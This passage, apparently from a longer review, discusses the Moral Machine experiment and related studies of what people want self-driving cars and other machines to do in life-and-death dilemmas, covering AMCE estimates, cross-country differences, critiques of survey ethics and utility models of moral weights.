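The Moral Machine is a conjoint experiment, a survey in which respondents choose between options that vary in several features at once, so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect. The usual estimate is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the average change in the probability that respondents choose an option when one feature changes and the others vary at random. Here, choosing an option means sparing a group. For age, the AMCE is

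$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\big[\Pr(\text{spared}\mid\text{younger},t) - \Pr(\text{spared}\mid\text{older},t)\big]$$

where *t* runs over the possible settings of the other features and *p(t)* is the weight that the analyst gives each setting.

Suppose respondents make 1,000 choices between a child and an older person, and only the crossing signals vary (all these numbers are invented).

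| Signals | Choices | Spare the child | Spare the older person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Child on red, older person on green | 200 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Child on green, older person on red | 200 | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |

If each setting counts equally, the AMCE is (0.60 + 0 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.50. Pooling all 1,000 choices would give 0.54, because the scenarios without signals would count three times as much as each of the others. The real site also showed scenarios without signals more often, and Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this. Equal weights are a convention, and the three settings do not occur equally often at real crossings.

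The average of 0.50 also doesn't show that respondents split evenly when the child was crossing on red and the older person on green, because the older person's legal crossing cancelled out the child's advantage in age. Sparing one group always means killing the other, so a difference of 0.50 means that respondents spared the child in 75% of choices and the older person in 25%, rather than each half the time.

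### The nine estimates

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine AMCEs. The last column of the table below shows each one converted to an approximate share of choices.

| Respondents tended to spare | AMCE | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
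| People crossing legally over people crossing illegally | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fitter over less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 53% |

Awad and colleagues describe the three strongest preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics. They also compared individual characters with an ordinary adult. Respondents spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often, and spared the criminal less often than the dog.

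With this many answers, chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. The estimates barely changed with a scenario's position in the session or the side of the screen where an outcome appeared. The effects were larger among people who opened a scenario's written description, so some of the others may have misread the small icons.

The ranking is less secure than the individual estimates because it depends on which groups the experiment set against each other. Men always faced women in the gender scenarios, and older characters always faced younger ones in the age scenarios. Awad and colleagues later added some scenarios with similar groups on both sides, but left them out of the main results. They expect that giving these scenarios equal representation would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, leave the effect of numbers unchanged, and increase the other three. The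 age effect would then drop to about 0.25, below the effect of crossing legally, even though people's preferences had not changed. Awad and colleagues thought this would make the comparison between features unfair, which is a reasonable ground for leaving the scenarios out, but a system designer still cannot treat the published order as the public's order of priorities.

The same feature can have effects of very different sizes in different scenarios. Respondents favoured humans over pets by 0.58 when equal numbers of each faced one another. In the completely random scenarios, a lone cat's probability of survival was only 0.16 lower than a lone adult's, probably because a lone character often faced a larger group and died whether it was a person or a cat.

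### Differences between countries

About half a million respondents completed an optional survey on their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, though the preference was stronger among women.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, put each country's nine AMCEs on a standard scale, and had an algorithm group the countries with the most similar results. It produced three clusters:

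- Western: North America and much of Europe, with the Scandinavian and Commonwealth countries forming groups of their own inside it.
- Eastern: countries such as Japan and Taiwan, together with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- Southern: Latin America, France, and some territories with French influence.

Respondents in the Eastern cluster favoured the young and people of high status much less than the others did, while those in the Southern cluster favoured them more. Southern respondents also favoured humans over pets less strongly, and women and fit characters more strongly. The three clusters differed little in how much they favoured pedestrians and people crossing legally. The same clusters appeared among respondents who looked only at the pictures, so differences in translation do not explain them.

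The standard scale makes it easy to mistake a weaker preference for an opposite one. Of the 130 countries, Japan had the weakest preference for saving more people. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports an AMCE of 0.374 for Japan, which means that Japanese respondents still saved the larger group in roughly 69% of choices. A rescaled version of the data scores the weakest country 0 and the strongest 1, so a reader who saw only those scores might conclude that Japanese respondents did not care how many people were saved.

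Awad and colleagues then compared the results with other facts about each country. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its answers differed too, with a rank correlation of 0.49. They also found these patterns:

- People in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives, and people in collectivist countries had a weaker preference for saving the young.
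- People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally.
- People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.
- People in countries where women's health and survival were better favoured women more.

Awad and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that the data are reliable, and random clicking would be unlikely to produce them. They do not claim to know the causes. People in unequal societies may learn to value lives unequally, or people with less egalitarian norms may tolerate both economic inequality and the unequal valuing of lives. The correlations are also between whole countries, so they do not show that a person who has lived with inequality will favour an executive over a homeless person.

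### What the averages leave out

The respondents were self-selected. Most of those who described themselves were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% were women. Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers from only one of the 130 countries, the United States, to match census figures for age, gender, income and education. Only the small preference for pedestrians changed noticeably. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reweighting assumes that, for example, 60-year-old women who played the game think like those who did not.

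The global average also depends on how countries are weighted. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, and the main figures give the most weight to countries with many respondents, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. Weighting every country equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, while weighting by population would let a few very large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues consider all three options defensible but open to criticism.

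In the scenarios, it is certain who is in front of the car and who will die. A real car's software might assign a 70% probability to a shape being a child, and a 5% probability to hitting it. Awad and colleagues admit that such certainty is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. The site is modelled on trolley problems, philosophers' dilemmas about runaway trams, and critics of these problems object that intuitions about such strange cases are unreliable. One defence, as Paulo and colleagues explain, is that the useful evidence comes from comparing similar cases that are equally strange. This defence suits the experiment, because an AMCE is an average of such comparisons. It does not help with risk, because comparing certain deaths cannot show how people would weigh a certain injury against a small chance of death.

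An AMCE also does not measure the share of people who hold a preference. An age effect of 0.50 could mean that every respondent spares the younger group three times out of four, or that half of them always spare the younger group and the other half ignore age. The average can even contradict the majority's preference. If 40% of respondents always save the young, and the other 60% lean slightly towards the old and save the young in 45% of their choices, the young survive in 67% of all choices, which gives an AMCE of 0.34 in their favour.

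An AMCE is also not a moral weight. The onlooker at the street corner who counts harm to a child double is using a multiplier of two, which a machine could apply to the child's column in a table of outcomes. An AMCE of 0.49 is not a multiplier of this kind, and it cannot be used to work out how many older people a respondent would sacrifice for one child. To get weights from these choices, researchers must fit a utility model to the data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), for instance, fits 24 weights to the answers from each country and then treats 137 countries as voters.

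### A third option

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that the Moral Machine could not detect a wish for equal treatment, because it made every respondent choose which group to kill. They imagine the site making people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but they would not show that the public wants racist cars.

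For their first study, they recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. They asked participants directly how cars should be programmed, one feature at a time. A random half of the participants had two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

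With two options, the results resembled the Moral Machine's. With three, most people chose equal treatment on every feature except the number of lives. The third option had not mentioned killing, which might have made it more attractive, so Bigman and Gray ran a second study with 843 Americans. They reworded the option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question.

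| Feature | Two options: save the favoured group | Three options: treat equally | Reworded third option: treat equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (women favoured) | 87.7% | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Age (children favoured) | 96.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Number (larger group favoured) | 99.6% | 39.7% | 17.9% |

In the second study, 88.8% also wanted the car to ignore fitness and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. But 53.1% preferred to spare people who were crossing legally.

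A third study asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car used only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether it had to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of respondents. This result is weaker evidence about age alone than about personal features as a group, because someone who wanted cars to favour children, but not executives, could choose the second car only by accepting its use of the other personal features too.

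### The reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They agree that the method affects the result and that their respondents could not state a preference for equality. But respondents could still act on that preference, because every scenario varied at least two features, so anyone who thought that cars should ignore age could choose based on another feature. If millions of people had done this, the age effect would have been close to zero and at the bottom of the ranking.

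Their second argument is that the wording favours equality. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds kind, whereas the other options openly describe killing. The equality option could just as accurately say that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray's own rewording was milder, yet it reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. People may also choose equality because it makes them look good.

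Asking about features separately also fails to show how people weigh them against each other. A designer who learns that people care about both age and the law still does not know what they would do about a child who runs into the road on a red signal. To find that out, the designer needs a method that puts the two in conflict.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page that users could open after a session, which had a slider for each of the nine features. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant giving both equal priority. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, 585,531 users in all. They still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course, the most common answer was equal priority, but these preferences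 had been weak in the scenarios too. The only real surprise was social status, because respondents had spared executives over homeless people in the scenarios but wanted equal treatment on the slider.

The slider data are the best evidence in the reply because the sliders offered an explicit equal option and used no loaded wording. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which was not always the middle. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict the decisions they had just made. The users had also already chosen between victims in 13 scenarios, and they were the same self-selected group.

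The first argument, that respondents could have ignored age, is weaker than it seems. A person can think that cars should not consider age and still save the child when the only options are to kill one person or another. Bigman and Gray assigned people to their two groups at random, so the groups should hold similar views. Yet 96.1% of the group that was forced to choose saved the children, compared with 22.2% of the other group. Most people who save children when forced to choose would apparently prefer a car that ignores age.

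### What each method measures

The two teams measured different things, so both results can be correct. The Moral Machine's scenarios show which features sway people's judgements when they must choose who dies. This is evidence about moral weights, but only as averages. Bigman and Gray asked people for a policy preference, meaning how they want the machine to decide. The sliders fall between the two, since respondents used them to rate how much a feature should matter without being asked about programming a car. None of these methods measures welfare, which here means how much the victims lose by dying.

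Bigman and Gray's question is more useful to a designer who wants to know which rule the public would accept, but "treat equally" does not describe what the car does. Paulo and colleagues point out that it could mean ignoring personal features and staying on course, or choosing at random. Random choice would kill the larger group about half the time, which hardly anyone wants. Only 0.3% of people in the first study said that cars should save fewer people, yet 39.7% chose to treat larger and smaller groups equally. This suggests that many who chose equal treatment were endorsing the equal value of human lives and had no particular procedure in mind. Awad and colleagues also suggest that people may have no settled view, and that each method may bring out a different part of what they think.

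### The German rule on personal features

Following public preferences could be wrong even if everyone agreed on how to measure them. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving published ethical rules for such dilemmas. Awad and colleagues describe the rules as the first official guidelines on the subject. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as respondents did. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, and leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

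The Moral Machine's third-largest effect therefore conflicts with the only official guidance then available for comparison, as do the preferences for women, fit people and people of high status. The case for the German rule is that everyone on the road has an equal claim to protection, which no majority can vote away. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70% elderly and votes for cars to save the elderly, but the size of that majority would be a poor reason to let younger people die.

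Age is the hardest case. Someone who favours children can argue that everybody is young once, so a rule that protects the young gives each person the same benefit over a lifetime. This argument doesn't work for gender or social status, because people don't all spend part of their lives as each gender, and few homeless people become executives. But people who are already old when the rule takes effect would have spent their youth without its protection. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what equal treatment requires, which can't be determined from how many participants chose each option.

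Rule 9 also forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. Awad and colleagues question how widely this requirement would be accepted, because countries differ in how much they tolerate pedestrians who break the law. These differences are a good reason to expect the requirement to be less popular in some countries, but they do not show that it is mistaken there.

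### Ethics by survey

The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole project. According to Paulo and colleagues, who examine his 2020 critique, he compares it to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would like. He thinks public morality develops slowly through history, art and experience, and that quick clicks in something like a computer game only record prejudice.

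He also objects that the law already forbids some of what respondents were choosing. In an English case from 1884, two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a cabin boy to save themselves were charged with murder. In 2000, English judges needed a long legal process to decide whether doctors could separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker one would die. Harris thinks it naive to settle such matters in advance with a program.

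Paulo and colleagues reply that laws can change, and that democratic lawmaking already responds to what the public wants within constitutional limits. A preference is not immoral just because it conflicts with current law. They add that a sailor in an emergency acts on the spot, whereas a regulator writes a general rule long before any accident. This difference makes advance regulation possible, but it can also be an argument against the regulator. German law may excuse a drowning man who pushes another off the only plank. On a conservative reading, the excuse covers only someone whose own life is at stake, so it would not protect an engineer in an office.

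Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found no evidence that training in philosophy protects people's moral judgements from the effects of wording and question order. If training offers no such protection, leaving the decision to philosophers would not avoid these weaknesses of surveys. A survey may still not be good enough, because philosophers at least have to publish their reasons, which others can attack, and the Moral Machine did not ask participants for theirs.

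Harris also criticises a more extreme view than the one Awad and colleagues express in most of their paper. They do not endorse valuing some people above others. They say that public preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy, that their data are not the final word, and that officials should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of what people think. In the accepted manuscript, they hope that governments will organise inclusive public consultations, and they call the preferences for pedestrians and for staying on course too weak to matter much for policy. A critic can fairly object to their bolder conclusion, in which they invite people to decide as a community what is right and to make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

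Awad and colleagues argue that even perfect ethical rules would be useless if people refused to buy or tolerate cars that followed them. They say a government that gives children no priority would have to explain why, and they think a backlash would be inevitable the first time a car sacrificed a child. The experiment did not test this prediction, because it never asked respondents what they would buy or tolerate. Bigman and Gray's third study comes closer to testing it, and its participants preferred the car that ignores personal features. If public acceptance is what matters, the evidence so far supports the German rule more than the Moral Machine's averages. Age may be an exception, because participants chose between two cars that each bundled several features together, so their choice doesn't show what they thought about age alone.

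The same manuscript warns that opinions may change once self-driving cars have killed identifiable people, and offers the 2018 results as a baseline for measuring that change. Researchers also use the results as a standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models the same kind of dilemma and scores each one by how close its nine AMCEs are to the human ones. A model with a perfect score would reproduce the forced choices of a mostly male, self-selected sample, including a preference for executives over homeless people that respondents did not show when they could answer with a slider.

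## Other experiments on what people want machines to do

In the Moral Machine experiment, people with nothing at stake chose between certain deaths, and they were never asked whether a machine should make the choice. Other researchers have changed these conditions. Some made respondents passengers in the car, some compared a machine with a person, some made the outcome uncertain, and some replaced the web page with a driving simulator.

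### A seat in the car

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans, who each received 25 cents. In most of the scenarios, a self-driving car could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger.

| Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
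| 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved one pedestrian, and more approved as the number rose |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if a relative is riding with you? | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
| 267 | Divide 100 points between several algorithms | The one that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for buying |
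| 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 393 | Would you consider buying the car? | Median of 21 if the government required it to minimise deaths, 59 if not |

Most participants approved of a car that they did not want to own. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each person does better still by not cooperating.

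For example, in an invented town of a million people, everyone both drives and walks. Ten times a year, a car has to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. The table gives a resident's yearly risk of dying in such a crash, in chances per million.

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 10 | 110 |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 100 |

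A protective car lowers its buyer's risk by 10 whatever her neighbours buy. If everyone buys one for that reason, everyone's risk is 100 instead of 10.

Governments often solve such problems by requiring everyone to cooperate, as with vaccinations for schoolchildren. Participants accepted a legal duty more readily for algorithms than for human drivers, but mostly opposed it even for algorithms. Such a law might also lead to more deaths by putting buyers off self-driving cars and delaying their adoption. Crashes that force this choice are rare, while self-driving cars might prevent up to 90% of all accidents, according to an estimate that Bonnefon and colleagues cite.

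The surveys are better evidence of a conflict in people's attitudes than of what they would actually buy. Participants answered the questions about buying just after imagining their own deaths, and sometimes a relative's. The last survey also can't separate dislike of regulation from dislike of the sacrifice, because the regulated car was the one that would kill them. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that this conflict reflects very early opinion on a new public issue and may not last.

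*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary on these surveys by Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), discussed the case of one passenger and ten pedestrians. They suggested that the conflict might disappear if people explicitly considered both the passenger's position and the pedestrians', according to *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*. Frank and colleagues later asked people to judge similar dilemmas as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that those who took the passenger's position were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most of them still preferred to sacrifice the passenger. This supports the finding about approval but does not test the finding about buying, because Frank and colleagues did not ask about purchases.

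Some people would have a self-driving car put its passengers at risk for reasons unrelated to the number of deaths. In *All things equal*, a set of interviews with experts on self-driving cars, eight argued that the car must avoid harming others because its occupant had chosen to take the risk of travelling. They did not change their minds when the interviewers altered the number of lives or the victims' ages. One applied the argument even to children in the car because their parents had accepted the danger, though the argument is weakest in this case because the children did not accept it themselves.

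### The same act by a robot and a person

People can judge a machine's decision in at least three ways: whether the act was permissible, how much blame the machine deserves, and whether a machine should have been deciding at all. These judgments can differ, since someone may think a machine should not be making a decision and still expect it to choose the right action.

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people. Participants read about a human or a robot who could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants considered the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the human. They blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot about equally for either choice.

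Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found a sharper contrast in three further studies, in which one death would save four people. Participants blamed a human more for acting and a robot more for failing to act. They judged robots that looked more human much as they judged people. Engineers therefore can't assume that a robot will escape criticism by doing nothing, at least if it looks like a machine.

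The contrast may also depend on how the one person dies. In an earlier experiment by Scheutz and Malle, the death was the means of saving the others. Participants judged the sacrifice more wrong and more blameworthy than inaction, whether a human or a robot made it.

Participants in the early experiments were all American. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared American and Japanese participants in two experiments and found parallel patterns of blame.

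Results from other settings are less consistent. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (*AI in the Sky*) found in three studies of a national security dilemma that people applied the same norms to humans and artificial agents but blamed them to different degrees. Meier, Wylie and Laham (*Who's to Blame?*) described humans and machines that followed or broke a norm in driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed humans and machines equally for breaking the norm. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reviews other experiments in which people judged machines less harshly than humans, and concludes that the evidence is mixed and depends strongly on context.

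One possible explanation is that people consider who acted mainly when it is unclear which act is right. Meier and colleagues described agents who had clearly broken or followed a norm, whereas people can defend either choice in a sacrificial dilemma. This would not explain every result, and none of these studies was designed to test it.

In Bonnefon and colleagues' survey on legal enforcement, participants rated a sacrifice about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it, with a median of 70 out of 100. This seems to conflict with the finding on permission, but the acts differed because the driver sacrificed himself and the algorithm sacrificed its passenger.

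### Whether a machine should decide at all

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of the third kind of judgement. In most of them, each participant read about either a human or a machine and rated how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. Between 239 and 242 people in the United States and Canada completed each study in the table. The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

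| Decision | Human | Machine | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

A bad result cannot explain the gap, because the gap remained when the child recovered. In another study, with 485 people, it also remained when the drone strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. But when the child died, participants rated even the doctor below the midpoint of 3. The surgery had a 5% chance of killing the child, and the doctor could not reach the child's parents.

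Bigman and Gray think the aversion comes partly from how people see machines' minds. Participants rated the machines lower on agency, the capacity to think and plan, and much lower on experience, the capacity to feel. Statistically, these ratings accounted for much of the gap. But when Bigman and Gray gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it claim emotions, its average experience rating rose from 1.14 to 1.95, while its acceptability hardly changed. They suggest that an emotional machine may also be unnerving, which would cancel the benefit. Until someone separates these effects, machines' perceived lack of feeling remains a plausible but unproven cause of the aversion.

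*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025) also found that people saw more moral agency in a human driver than in an AI. The driver's decision affected these ratings more than whether the driver was a human or an AI. When both chose to save the person in the car, participants rated their moral agency about the same.

Better performance reduces the aversion if people can see it. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people to choose between a doctor and a computer for the surgery decision. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. The others preferred the doctor, although he would produce twenty fewer good outcomes per hundred decisions. In another version, each participant saw only one decision-maker, and a computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63, against 2.94 for a doctor with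 75%. The difference could be due to chance, but the computer's higher success rate clearly no longer helped it. The preference for the computer depended on what people could compare it with, just as the answers about equal treatment changed when there was a third option.

Most people were willing to let the computer give advice. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people three options, 64 chose the doctor advised by the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the computer alone.

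Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues found less support for AI advice in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025). They ran eight experiments with 5,837 people on end-of-life care, mostly for unconscious patients. Participants approved less of a decision to withdraw life support when an AI doctor was involved, and limiting the AI to a recommendation did not raise approval. The two results are compatible, because someone can prefer that a doctor take AI advice on a risky operation and still not want an AI to recommend that a patient die.

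The gap also disappeared when the doctors kept life support on, and when they actively ended the patient's life, for example by removing a respirator at the patient's demand. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that the patient's autonomy matters here, since the machine is then carrying out someone else's wish. Doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself accounted for part of the gap elsewhere. A hospital could address those doubts more easily than a belief that machines cannot feel.

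### Probabilities instead of certain deaths

It is rarely certain before a real crash who will die. Suppose a car can brake in its lane, with a 30% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 20% chance of killing another. Swerving leads to fewer expected deaths (0.2 rather than 0.3), so someone who wants to minimise expected harm would have the car swerve.

Meder and colleagues gave respondents choices of this type, sometimes with the probabilities and sometimes without. Respondents took the probabilities into account when they had them, but they also tended to treat staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when another manoeuvre had lower expected harm. A default is useful because other road users can predict it and the car's estimates may be wrong. Someone who prefers it may therefore doubt the numbers in the example rather than think the extra 0.1 deaths are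 unimportant.

*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants programmed their own car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the choice shifted with the risk of injury. The paper calls saving the pedestrians the utilitarian choice, which is accurate when everyone faces the same risk. But if the driver has a 90% risk of serious injury and each pedestrian has a 10% risk, saving the pedestrians prevents 0.5 expected injuries and saving the driver prevents 0.9, so a participant who switches to the driver is still minimising harm.

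Everyday driving also divides risk among road users when no crash is imminent. A car that leaves more room for a cyclist, for example, moves closer to oncoming traffic and shifts some risk to its own passenger. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) used interactive pictures of traffic to ask a representative sample of people in Germany which manoeuvres they preferred. Their preferences differed significantly from simple collision avoidance, and participants were willing to take on risk themselves to benefit other road users.

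This attitude is more generous than the American answers about buying cars would suggest. The surveys differ in country, sample and method, but the most important difference may be the size of the sacrifice. A passenger gives up very little when the car leaves a cyclist another half metre, while the car in the American surveys would certainly kill its passenger. The social dilemma might therefore be much milder for the small risks involved in nearly all driving than it is for certain death.

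When outcomes are uncertain, people still care about reducing harm, but they do not consistently choose the option with the lowest expected harm. Krügel and Uhl's result alone does not show that participants rejected minimising expected harm, because avoiding collisions is a different aim. For example, a driver can reduce expected harm by accepting a higher chance of scraping a parked car to lower the chance of hitting a cyclist. The preference for a default is more direct evidence, because respondents kept to the default when another manoeuvre had a lower expected loss.

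### Behind the wheel

Questionnaires give people time to think and let them claim they would behave better than they actually would. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber et al., 2017) instead put participants at the wheel of a car in virtual reality. They had to choose between two lanes, knowing they would hit whoever was in the lane they chose. They mostly spared the larger group, as most people do in questionnaires.

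This makes it less likely that respondents express a preference for saving more people only when they have time to compose an answer. The simulator is still not a test of real behaviour, since nobody in it could die. The participants were also driving the car themselves, so Faulhaber and colleagues need a further argument to turn the participants' choices into the guidelines for self-driving cars that their subtitle promises. Malle's robot experiments are a reason for caution, because people do not always want a machine to do what they would accept from a person.

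*Autonomous Vehicles Enabled by the Integration of IoT, Edge Intelligence, 5G*, a review of the technology, describes a study in which people who programmed a car were more willing than people who drove a simulator to endanger the car's occupants instead of pedestrians. A company writing the software needs to know which policy people prefer, and the choices people made when programming are closer to that.

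### Across countries

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode, with no self-driving cars in it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people who used it. A trolley is about to kill five workers, and the site asks what a man standing nearby should do. He has a different way of saving them in each of three scenarios:

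- Switch: he can divert the trolley to another track, where it will kill one worker.
- Loop: he can divert it to a track where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five.
- Footbridge: he can push a large man in front of it.

On average across countries, 81% of participants endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. One person dies and five survive in every case, so a rule that only counts deaths would score the three sacrifices equally. The 30-point drop from Switch to Footbridge must come from something other than the number of deaths, such as using a person's body as a means or pushing him by hand. A machine that takes its values from Switch will therefore be wrong about Footbridge.

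Awad and colleagues think such a universal order is best explained by basic features of human thinking. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no evidence for this, though it cites a 45-country study with broadly consistent results. Awad and colleagues' sample is also a weak basis for claims about everyone, since roughly a third of it was young, college-educated men.

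The level of support varied much more than the order did. People were more willing to endorse the sacrifice in countries where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones, with a correlation of 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge. Awad and colleagues note that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, and that this matters more where friends are hard to replace. If they are right, some answers partly reflect how respondents want to look. That could be one reason people are more willing to let a robot make the sacrifice than a human, since they don't expect a robot to be a loyal friend, but this is speculation.

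Bigman and Gray wondered whether people in Japan, who may be more used to robots, would be more willing to let machines make moral decisions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. On average, 57% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable with both. However, someone may be uneasy in a driverless car only because she expects it to crash, so these answers don't directly measure whether people approve of machines making moral decisions. Differences between countries explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes, so nationality is a weak predictor of any one person's attitudes.

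### Where the methods agree

The preference for saving more people appears among paid survey participants, volunteers on a website and drivers in a simulator. These samples have different weaknesses, so a single flaw is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern. The clearest exception is Bigman and Gray's later survey, in which many people chose equal treatment instead.

The methods agree much less on how strong the preference is. In Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, 23% approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and about three quarters approved when it saved ten. Support also falls when the victim's body is used to save others, and a preferred default can outweigh a small reduction in expected harm. A designer can't work out from these percentages how much extra risk to a passenger is acceptable for a given reduction in risk to a cyclist.

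Studies have found that people are reluctant to let machines make decisions in driving, parole, medicine and war, but one team ran most of these studies, with North American participants. Laakasuo and colleagues also found this reluctance for withdrawing life support, but not for every medical decision. The findings on blame conflict the most, so a company could not use them to predict whether the public would blame its robot more or less than a human who did the same thing.

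## Estimating moral weights from people's choices

The Moral Machine's averages don't show how many adults people treat as equal to one child, or whether people still favour a child who is crossing on red. Researchers estimate these trade-offs by fitting a utility model. They look for numbers that, when added up for each outcome, predict which outcome people chose. These numbers are estimates of the respondents' moral weights.

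### From characters to a probability

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presents a utility model for the Moral Machine. In an invented case that illustrates the model, a car can either swerve and save two adults and a child, who are all crossing on red, or stay on course and save its two passengers.

Each outcome starts as a character vector, a list that counts who survives. Kim and colleagues' vector has 24 entries, including one for each of the site's twenty characters. The invented case has three entries, for adults, children, and people crossing on red. Swerving gives (2, 1, 3) and staying gives (2, 0, 0).

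A matrix of zeros and ones then turns characters into features. For swerving,

$$A\,\Theta_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row counts people, adults and child together. The middle row counts children, and the bottom row counts people crossing on red. The real matrix has 18 rows. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) lists the features, which include male, female, young, old, pregnancy, doctor, criminal, passenger and illegal crossing, as well as whether the car intervenes by swerving. Because a female doctor is both female and a doctor, an answer about her is also evidence about male doctors and other women.

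Each respondent has a weight *w* for every feature, and the utility of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features:

$$u(\Theta)=w^{\top}A\,\Theta$$

Suppose a respondent's weights are 1 per person, 0.5 extra per child, and −0.7 per person crossing on red.

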